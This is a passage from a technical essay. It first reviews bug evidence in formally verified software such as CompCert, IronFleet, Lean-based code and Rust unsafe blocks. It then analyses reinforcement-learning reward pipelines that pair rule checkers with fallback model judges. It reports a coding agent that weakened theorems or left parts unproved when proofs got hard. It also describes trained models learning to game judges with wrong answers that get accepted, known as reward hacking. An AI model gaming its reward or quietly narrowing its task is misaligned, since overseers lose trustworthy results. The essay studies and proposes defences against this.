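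The results are easy to misread because verification can raise the unproved code's share of the bugs without adding any. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, with 80 in its core and 20 in the code around it. If developers prove the core correct and fix everything the proof exposes, all the remaining bugs will be in the surrounding code. Its share will have risen from 20% to 100%, but it will still have the same 20 bugs. To show that verification pushes faults into the unproved part, researchers would have to find more than 20 there.

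### A compiler with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program, as long as the source has a defined meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it along with ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have a single correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions printed. If one version's output differed from the majority, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug.

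Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Voting among compilers worked well because the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, whereas model judges often share errors.

CompCert's first silent error involved a comparison between −1 and a value that is always 0 or 1. CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number, which made it more than four billion, so it got the comparison wrong. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which had no proof. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. As a result, CompCert could produce an impossible instruction, but the next tool in the chain rejected it.

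CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested the early 2011 development version using about six years of processor time and never found it generating wrong code. Every other compiler they tested did so at least once.

Csmith's programs had no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, and they mainly exercised the optimising stages in the middle of a compiler, where CompCert has its proof. The result is therefore strong evidence for those stages and weaker for the rest. CompCert's later history fits this pattern. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, report no problems in the verified parts and trace most of the problems elsewhere to the final step, which expands and prints the assembly code.

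### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. The protocols for doing this are hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose protocols had been proved correct. They searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. The last column of the table shows how many of these bugs their testing kit, PK, can detect.

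| Location | Bugs | Example | Detected by PK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer joining the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in pieces | 10 |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the solver had crashed | 2 |
| Specifications | 2 | A test for missing data repeated the condition above it, so it always passed | 1 |
| Proved protocols | 0 | | |

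The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Most bugs in the joining layer came from wrong assumptions about the outside world, for example that the network never loses or duplicates a message.

One of those 11 bugs crashed code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified source. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory for nested function calls while working out what to send it. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it needs, so it didn't rule out this crash.

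IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the checker's output at the message that listed zero errors, so it missed the next message, which reported that the solver had crashed. When this happened, the tool passed any program, including programs that asserted something false. The same kind of bug could affect any pipeline that reads a checker's verdict from text.

IronFleet's developers dispute one of the specification bugs. Their server discards duplicate requests, but the specification doesn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and had never meant to guarantee this behaviour, but an application that relied on it could still go wrong.

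The zero in the last row is partly to be expected, because protocol bugs are a minority even in systems without proofs. Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs from a year of reports on four such systems, and only 12 were in the protocols. Most of the others were in storage and management tools, which the prototypes largely lack. Of the 58 bugs in communication, recovery, logging and the protocol itself, 12 (21%) were in the protocol. If the prototypes had the same mix, 11 bugs would all fall outside the protocol by chance about 8% of the time. The long search specifically for protocol bugs makes chance a less likely explanation.

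### Verified code written by AI agents

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which a programmer had Claude look for faults in a program with Lean proofs. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn about the proofs and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling about 106 million executions.

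The tests found no memory faults in the verified code, but they found one in Lean's runtime system, which every compiled Lean program relies on, and a crash in lean-zip's unverified archive parser. The release notes for Lean 4.29.1, dated 14 April 2026, list a fix for the runtime fault and extra checks that turn similar errors into crashes.

The absence of memory faults is weak evidence about the proofs, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, proved or not. Even the unverified parser had no memory fault of its own. The tools also mainly detect crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about whether the output is correct. The locations of the two faults are more informative, since both were outside what the proofs covered.

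Another agent-written program had a bug much like CompCert's PowerPC problem, where the formal model had left out a fact about the processor. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that Claude Code wrote and proved correct in 34 days. A test showed that the compiler was storing values in a processor register that macOS reserves for itself. Rinard thinks a proof could easily have missed this, because the formal model describes the processor but not the operating system.

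### Proofs that nobody runs

HACL\* is a library of verified cryptographic code used in Firefox and Linux. A tool turns its 245,000 lines of verified source code into C. The library also has 1,800 lines of unverified C, little more than 1% of its total C, to handle differences between platforms. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that in nine years the project found two bugs in its specifications, while bugs in the unverified C were more common.

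Bhargavan is chief research scientist at Cryspen, whose newer library, libcrux, is partly verified. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. The same day, Symbolic Software, a consultancy in a public dispute with Cryspen, reported three bugs in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs.

One of the three is simple to check. The encryption standard ML-KEM includes a step that multiplies a number *x* by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, a program adds half the divisor before dividing and then drops the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for dividing by 3,329. With *x* = 0 and *d* = 1, the specification's formula gives 1,664 / 2 = 832, but the correct answer is 0.

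The running code did this step correctly, but the specification did not match it. No valid proof could have shown that they matched, so a full check would have exposed the mistake. However, the default build settings made the verifier accept the relevant proofs without checking them. The same kind of setting hid a false claim that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit.

Bhargavan's post says that every change to the code must pass verification again before merging. According to Symbolic Software, nothing in the repository ever turned on the full check for the slowest modules. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "verification" means a check run with the default settings. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), CompCert avoids this problem because its build process checks the proof every time someone builds the compiler from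 source.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) gives the consultancy's fuller count of 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in a verified library from AWS, but the two projects differed in how well they documented what they had proved and whether their automated builds ran the proofs.

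### Rust's unsafe blocks

The programming language Rust provides evidence on a much larger scale. Its compiler rejects code that could misuse memory, so it works like a sound checker for that one property. Some jobs, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the compiler cannot check, and programmers must put these in blocks marked `unsafe`.

*Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examines 186 memory-safety bugs, including every one in Rust software that had an entry in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities by the end of 2020. All but one required unsafe code, and the exception was a compiler bug. This mostly confirms that the compiler works, since it is supposed to prevent memory bugs in safe code.

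A bug in an unsafe block can still cause errors in code outside it. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a function uses unsafe code to build a list that shares memory with a temporary piece of text. The program releases that memory when the function returns, so the list then points to freed memory. A programmer who calls the function and reads the list triggers the bug despite writing only safe code. The compiler cannot determine whether a function containing unsafe code is safe to call, so it relies on the programmer's declaration.

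Rust's guarantee also covers only memory bugs. *RustGo* (2026) counts 131 of these among 581 vulnerabilities reported in Rust software between 2016 and 2023, so more than three-quarters were of other kinds.

Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. It was in an unsafe block, and Google fixed it before release. The rate is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

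The Linux kernel's Rust code received its first CVE in December 2025. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68260 kernel* (2025) traces the bug to an unsafe operation in code for communication between programs. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2025), noted that the bug could only cause a crash and that the kernel's C code had received 159 CVEs the same day. But the kernel has far more C than Rust, so these counts are weak evidence of which language has the lower rate of CVEs.

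### Whether verification pushes faults into the unproved part

The Android figures are the closest thing here to a test of this idea. About 4% of Android's Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as Android's C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. If the compiler's guarantee were pushing faults into unsafe code, the rate there should be higher than in ordinary C, but it is far lower.

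People have had much longer to find bugs in the C and C++ code, and Google is evaluating its own decision to adopt Rust, but any resulting bias would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold difference. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe blocks benefit from extra scrutiny and that most of Rust's checks still apply inside them. The extra scrutiny may come partly from the guarantee, since reviewers know which 4% to read most carefully.

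Verification can create new places for faults. *Combining Type Checking and Formal Verification for Lightweight OS Correctness* (2025) describes an operating system in which researchers verified only selected functions. They had to describe the behaviour of every outside function that the verified code calls, and the verifier accepts these descriptions without proof. A mistake in one of them is a fault that wouldn't exist without the verification.

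Other boundary code would be necessary even without verification. Verdi's server, for example, would still have to read requests from the network. None of these studies compared the same system built with and without proofs, so they can't separate the faults that verification adds from those it leaves in place.

### Testing the boundary

Fonseca and colleagues' PK kit leaves the proved code alone and tests what surrounds it in three main ways:

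- It disturbs the environment, for example by duplicating network messages, interrupting disk writes or returning errors from the operating system.
- It gives the verifier programs that should fail and confirms that they do.
- It disables random pieces of the implementation and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification doesn't require those pieces.

The third method found the gap in IronFleet's specification, but the average number of attempts it needed ranged from 18 to 8,015, depending on the function. The researchers built the kit after finding the 16 bugs, so its score of 13 out of 16 doesn't measure what share of new bugs it would catch.

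The same methods would work on a pipeline that combines a checker with a judge. For the Paris trip, a tester could submit a booking that exceeds the budget and a record with no arrival date, and check that the pipeline labels neither one "safe".

This kind of testing is practical because the boundary is usually small. According to *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025), three-quarters of unsafe blocks contain at most 21 instructions, so a fuzzer can concentrate on them. Even so, *UnsafeChecker* (2026), a tool that looks for places where unsafe code violates the guarantees of the safe functions around it, helped find 45 new bugs that developers or security experts have acknowledged.

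Developers can also make the boundary smaller. The engineers of the nuclear safety platform that uses CompCert strictly avoid the compiler's unproved extensions. Axon's optimising stages have no proof, but each must supply a certificate showing that its output matches its input, and a verified program checks the certificate. A bug in an optimisation can then reduce speed but cannot produce wrong code, provided the trusted base is correct.

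### Accidental bugs and deliberate ones

Nearly all of this evidence is about accidental mistakes. Monniaux and Boulmé rely on mistakes being accidental when they assess Coq, the proof assistant that checks CompCert's proof. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, and its developers record whether someone could trigger each one by accident. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger such a bug in a way that allowed a faulty optimisation and also escaped inspection and testing.

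That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants a false proof to pass. Fonseca and colleagues similarly note that bugs in verification tools matter more if the programmer is an adversary.

Even a producer that isn't hostile can move work outside the proof. When proofs became difficult, Rinard's agent sometimes weakened the theorem, added assumptions or left parts unproved, and explained why this was acceptable. Rinard was supervising and could push it to continue. Without supervision, the project could have ended up with more unproved code than planned. A producer that gained from passing could go further and place every fault outside the proof, as in the earlier calculation that moved all the bad items to the fallback region. The low bug counts for CompCert and Android don't show how often this would happen.

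Random testing is also much weaker against a deliberate fault. If a fault appears only when a 64-bit number in the input has one exact value, 106 million random inputs have about a one in 170 billion chance of triggering it. Some fuzzers learn from the program's behaviour and would do better, but someone hiding a fault could plan for that. A better defence is for a person to read all of the few hundred lines of boundary code, because a reader can notice a suspicious condition without guessing the value that triggers it.

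## Training a model against a rule checker with a fallback judge

Most faults in partly verified software are accidental. Training a model is a harsher test of a pipeline, because if a developer uses the pipeline's verdicts as the reward, every wrong answer that passes makes similar answers more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model tends to learn the mistakes that the pipeline accepts most readily, even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

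The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the size of the adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the rest of its group:

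advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If only one attempt in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about 2.5, but if six pass, each has an advantage of only about 0.5. A wrongly accepted answer therefore has the most influence on problems the model hardly ever solves. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

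### What matching rules miss

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers for mathematics, both on fixed sets of answers and during training. For the fixed sets, they collected 8,000 answers to problems from four datasets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each as right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two people (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

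They then tested three sets of matching rules on answers from the strongest model in the collection. About 99% or more of the answers the rules accepted were right, although the rules aren't sound checkers. But the simplest set, which mostly compares strings, rejected about 14% of right answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset. The other two sets can interpret mathematical notation and rejected 7% to 8% of right answers on average. In one example, the rules rejected an angle of 45° because the stored answer was π/4, the same angle in radians.

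The rules missed a larger share of right answers outside mathematics, between 42% and 65% on questions from fields such as physics and finance. They also missed more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match. The rules can therefore become less accurate as training improves the model.

### Putting a judge behind the rules

Huang and colleagues kept every answer the rules accepted and sent only the rejected answers to a judge. Their first judge was an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the fixed sets, adding it raised the average share of correct answers that were accepted from 93% to 96%, but the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 99.5% to 98%.

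The judge was weaker on the cases it decided than these overall figures suggest. It recognised only about half of the right answers that the rules had rejected, and about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Even so, the judge helped in training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, it averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. It reached 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the judge added, which increased training time by 25.7%. Each score after training comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so some of the 2.3-point difference could be luck.

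The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 examples of correct judging. It now recognised 62% of the right answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were correct, up from 68%. But models trained with the fine-tuned judge did worse.

| Verifier used in training | Mathematics, first dataset | Mathematics, second dataset | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
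| Rules only | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules, then the off-the-shelf judge | 57.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rules, then general-verifier, a judge from another team | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rules, then the researchers' fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

On the first dataset, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps. At each checkpoint, the researchers had GPT-4o mark answers to 1,000 training problems, and these marks fell steeply towards the end of the run. The model had learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, which is known as reward hacking. The reward and GPT-4o's marks began to diverge in the same way after about 400 steps on the second dataset and 200 on the science questions. The science model finished slightly below the 36.4% it had scored before training.

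### Why the fixed tests gave no warning

The fixed sets and the fine-tuning examples contained ordinary answers from models that had never trained against the judge, so neither showed how it would treat the unusual answers that training can produce.

Huang and colleagues later tested the judges on 13 types of deliberately bad answer. Their main results cover six of these types. Fine-tuning had made the judge more likely to accept five of them, with one acceptance rate rising from 21.7% to 35.0%. It had cut the acceptance rate for the sixth by about half, yet this was one of the two types that the model had exploited most in training. A judge's acceptance rate is evidently not enough to predict which weakness a model will exploit.

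*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a better way to predict which type of bad answer a model will exploit first. Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so the paper multiplied the two rates. For example, if a model makes 256 attempts per step, a type of answer that it produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A type with rates of 0.5% and 90% earns only about one. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited the judge, the first type it exploited had the highest product. The type that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

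Lyu and colleagues also retested Huang's two judges without any matching rules. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the off-the-shelf judge in one of three. So the off-the-shelf judge was not safe either, though it had caused no visible trouble in Huang's experiment.

Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned their model to produce suspicious answers more often, because it had produced only 19 in 174,760 attempts. Without this step, no exploitation appeared in 300 training steps. Huang's runs were much larger, with 8,192 attempts per step. At the rate Lyu and colleagues saw, a run of that size would produce about 400 suspicious answers in 450 steps. The two studies trained different models, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how a larger run can reinforce behaviour that looks negligible in a small test.

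Huang and colleagues had more success with xVerify-3B, a judge that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout, and accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition was highest at the end of training. They suggest that written reasoning gives an answer more opportunity to steer the judge. Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation of a smaller version of xVerify either, so xVerify-3B's size probably doesn't explain the result.

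There is still little evidence for avoiding judges that write out their reasoning. General-verifier is one such judge, and models trained with it improved on all three datasets. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a review of 58 studies, also describes an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed with a judge that gave binary verdicts. A developer can reasonably prefer a direct-verdict judge, but should test it just as thoroughly.

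Huang's experiments trained only a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly on mathematics, with judges of up to 3 billion parameters. The reference was GPT-4o, whose labels the researchers had also used to select the judge's fine-tuning examples. Any mistake that GPT-4o and the judge shared would have stayed hidden, so the true gap may have been larger. Frontier models are far more capable and might find weaknesses that a small model never reaches. They might also solve more problems honestly and so have less to gain from a bad answer.

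### The trained model controls the route

With this kind of fallback, an answer passes if either the rules or the judge accepts it. Suppose the rules accept a share *a* of some type of wrong answer, and the judge accepts a share *j* of those that the rules reject. Then the pipeline accepts

*a* + (1 − *a*)*j*

of them. If *a* is 1% and *j* is 60%, the pipeline accepts 60.4%. The strictness of the rules gives almost no protection, because a rejection only passes the answer on to the judge.

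The same arrangement works well for right answers. If the rules reject 14% of them and the judge also rejects half of those, the pipeline rejects only 7%. The developer gets fewer false rejections, but also any false acceptances the judge adds.

In use, the mix of questions and answers largely determines how many cases reach the judge. In training, the model can change that mix. Any answer that the rules can't match goes to the judge, so the model can reach the judge on every problem by changing how it answers. Training can therefore produce the outcome in the earlier calculation, where all 1,000 bad items end up in the fallback region, without anyone planning it.

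Whether the change increases the model's reward depends on how often honest answers succeed. Lyu and colleagues trained on two pools of problems, a hard one that the original model solved 17% of the time and an easier one that it solved 76% of the time. A bad answer that the judge accepts 60% of the time does better than an honest attempt on the hard pool and worse on the easier one. The researchers observed exploitation only on the hard pool. Adding easier problems might therefore reduce the risk, although a developer usually wants the model to learn from hard ones.

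A developer could instead require both the rules and the judge to accept an answer. The model could then no longer get around the rules by failing them and leaving the decision to the judge. But the judge was added to accept correct answers that the rules reject, and it could no longer do that.

### Errors that a model can and cannot exploit

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the effect of a verifier's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the model can learn to trigger them. If errors are random, a simple model of training predicts that they weaken the learning signal by a factor of

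*J* = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

Rules that accept no wrong answers and miss 14% of right ones have a *J* of 0.86. If adding a judge means that 2% of wrong answers are accepted and 7% of right ones are missed, *J* rises to 0.91. This is an improvement if the errors are random. But if the model can learn to produce the kind of wrong answer the judge accepts, the share of wrong answers accepted will rise above 2%.

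Training can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. But in another, which used simple arithmetic problems, a false acceptance that the model could trigger at will reduced accuracy from 86% to 0.6%. When the same kind of trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

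Some errors are neither random nor easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 programming tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a larger set of about 105. The original tests always accept the same wrong programs, so their errors don't average out. Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests than with the larger set.

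On new tasks, however, the models trained with the larger set were only 0.2 points ahead, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points at 95% confidence. The share of rewards going to programs that failed the extra tests also stayed at around 15% throughout training. Nearly half of these programs were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. The models had made the same mistakes before training, and training didn't make them noticeably more common.

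One likely reason is that a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless for most others, whereas a weakness in a judge can earn rewards on every problem. Zhang's study also had no fallback judge, so the models had no other way to earn a reward. It covered models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth either, although the test on one of them could easily have missed a moderate increase.

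Zhang predicted where the false rewards would occur by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests. The predicted ranking of tasks closely matched their later ranking by false rewards (correlation 0.80). Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false rewards. This check takes little compute and can be run before training if a stronger set of tests exists.

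The studies in Gupta and Joshi's review cover a narrow range of models. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few trained models with more than 32 billion parameters. TinyV, one of the reviewed methods, also consults a small judge only after the rules reject an answer. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer, but its developers did not report how often the judge accepted wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often wrong answers are accepted and correct ones rejected, using the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

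### Keeping the rules in charge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta for AI agents working in a simulated smartphone, requires both kinds of check to pass. Its verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a correct sequence prepared by people. Fields such as the email's identifier must match exactly, while a model judges flexible text such as the message. On 450 human-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a judge alone.

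The agent still exploited an early version of this verifier during training. This happened in search tasks, where the agent looks something up and sends the user an answer. That message is the only action the verifier examines, so the exact checks had very little to test and the verdict depended almost entirely on the judge. The researchers added a second model-based check, which evaluates the message's style regardless of the task, and saw no further exploitation in follow-up experiments.

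This repair worked against the weakness they had found, but a model might learn to exploit another. The case also shows why a developer should measure coverage separately for each type of task. Exact checks may decide most of a verdict on average but almost none of it for one type of task, and training is likely to cause problems there.

HERO, another method from Meta, uses a learned score without letting it overrule the rules. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, first divide the attempts at a problem into those the rules accept and those they reject. A reward model then ranks the attempts within each group:

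- rejected attempts receive a reward between −α and α
- accepted attempts receive a reward between 1 − β and 1 + β.

If α and β are both 0.05, the best rejected answer gets 0.05 and the worst accepted one gets 0.95, so a high score from the reward model can't lift a rejected answer above an accepted one. It could in the weighted sum that Peng and colleagues used. Tao and colleagues report that simply blending the two signals made training unstable.

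They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems with answers that rules can check easily, then tested it on other problems.

| Reward used in training | Easily checked problems | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

With hard-to-check training problems, HERO's lead over the rules alone grew on easily checked tests (56.8% against 47.4%) but shrank on hard-to-check ones (56.5% against 54.2%). Replacing the reward model with one about ten times larger made little difference.

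Under HERO, a model could still benefit from fooling the reward model on problems where the rules reject every attempt, because the only differences in reward there come from the reward model. Setting α to 0.05 may not keep the reward model's influence small, because the standard GRPO formula divides by the group's standard deviation and so enlarges small differences. Tao and colleagues see the reward model's role on these problems as an advantage, since the model would learn nothing from the rules alone, and they found that ranking rejected attempts helped more than ranking accepted ones.

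### What to monitor during training

The easiest thing to monitor is the share of rewards that come from the fallback. A program can record whether the rules accepted each rewarded answer or only the judge did. On Huang's fixed sets, the off-the-shelf judge would have accounted for roughly 4% of all acceptances. If a model starts exploiting the judge with answers that the rules reject, this share has to rise. It can also rise because the model is improving and giving more right answers that the rules miss, so someone needs to look at the answers before deciding what to do. The record should separate types of task, since a jump in one small category might not show in the overall average.

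Developers should also track the gap between the training reward and an independent reference. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) could measure this gap precisely, because they trained models to explain the decisions of access-control programs, and software can work out every valid reason for such a decision. One checker gave full credit to explanations that padded the relevant reasons with irrelevant ones. By the end of training, its average score was 0.94, while the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87. The faulty checker was ordinary code, so a pipeline without a judge needs this comparison too.

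Developers can learn more from how the gap between reward and accuracy changes over time than from its size. In Zhang's study, the reward was too high throughout, but the share of false rewards didn't grow and they barely harmed the models. In Huang's, the gap opened suddenly and accuracy fell. Marking 1,000 answers at each checkpoint, as Huang and colleagues did, is enough to detect a gap like the 20-point one that developed on the science questions.

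The reference can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the trained model's answers also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used as their reference. Humans should therefore grade some of the answers, especially when the reward and the reference come from similar models.

The third thing to monitor is the error rate among answers that only the judge accepted. These need their own random sample, because if they make up 4% of rewarded answers, an audit of 100 rewarded answers would include only about four of them. Auditing 100 judge-only acceptances would give a usable error rate. For Huang's off-the-shelf judge, that rate would start at about one in three. If it climbs well above its starting level, the developer should pause training, repair the judge and resume from a checkpoint saved before the rise.

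Audits can also correct the reward directly. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to allocate a limited number of expensive checks among answers that had passed a cheap one. They started with a model already exploiting the cheap check in about a quarter of its attempts at programming problems. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first reduced this rate to nearly zero within about ten steps. Auditing groups in random order left it between 36% and 52%, despite using about twice as many expensive checks. The order matters because a bad answer has the largest advantage when few others in its group pass.

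The size of the penalty also mattered. If four attempts in a group are exploits and the other twelve are ordinary failures, giving all sixteen the same low reward makes every advantage zero, so training on that group does not discourage exploits. The researchers therefore gave a caught exploit a lower reward than an ordinary failure. On a second set of tasks, the method came within about two points of auditing every pass while using 28% as many checks, though it depends on those checks being reliable.

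Audits that target suspicious groups can't estimate how common bad answers are overall, because the sample isn't random. If audit results change the reward, the model is also training against the audit and may learn to get past it. Developers who use audits this way should keep a separate random sample whose results never affect the reward.
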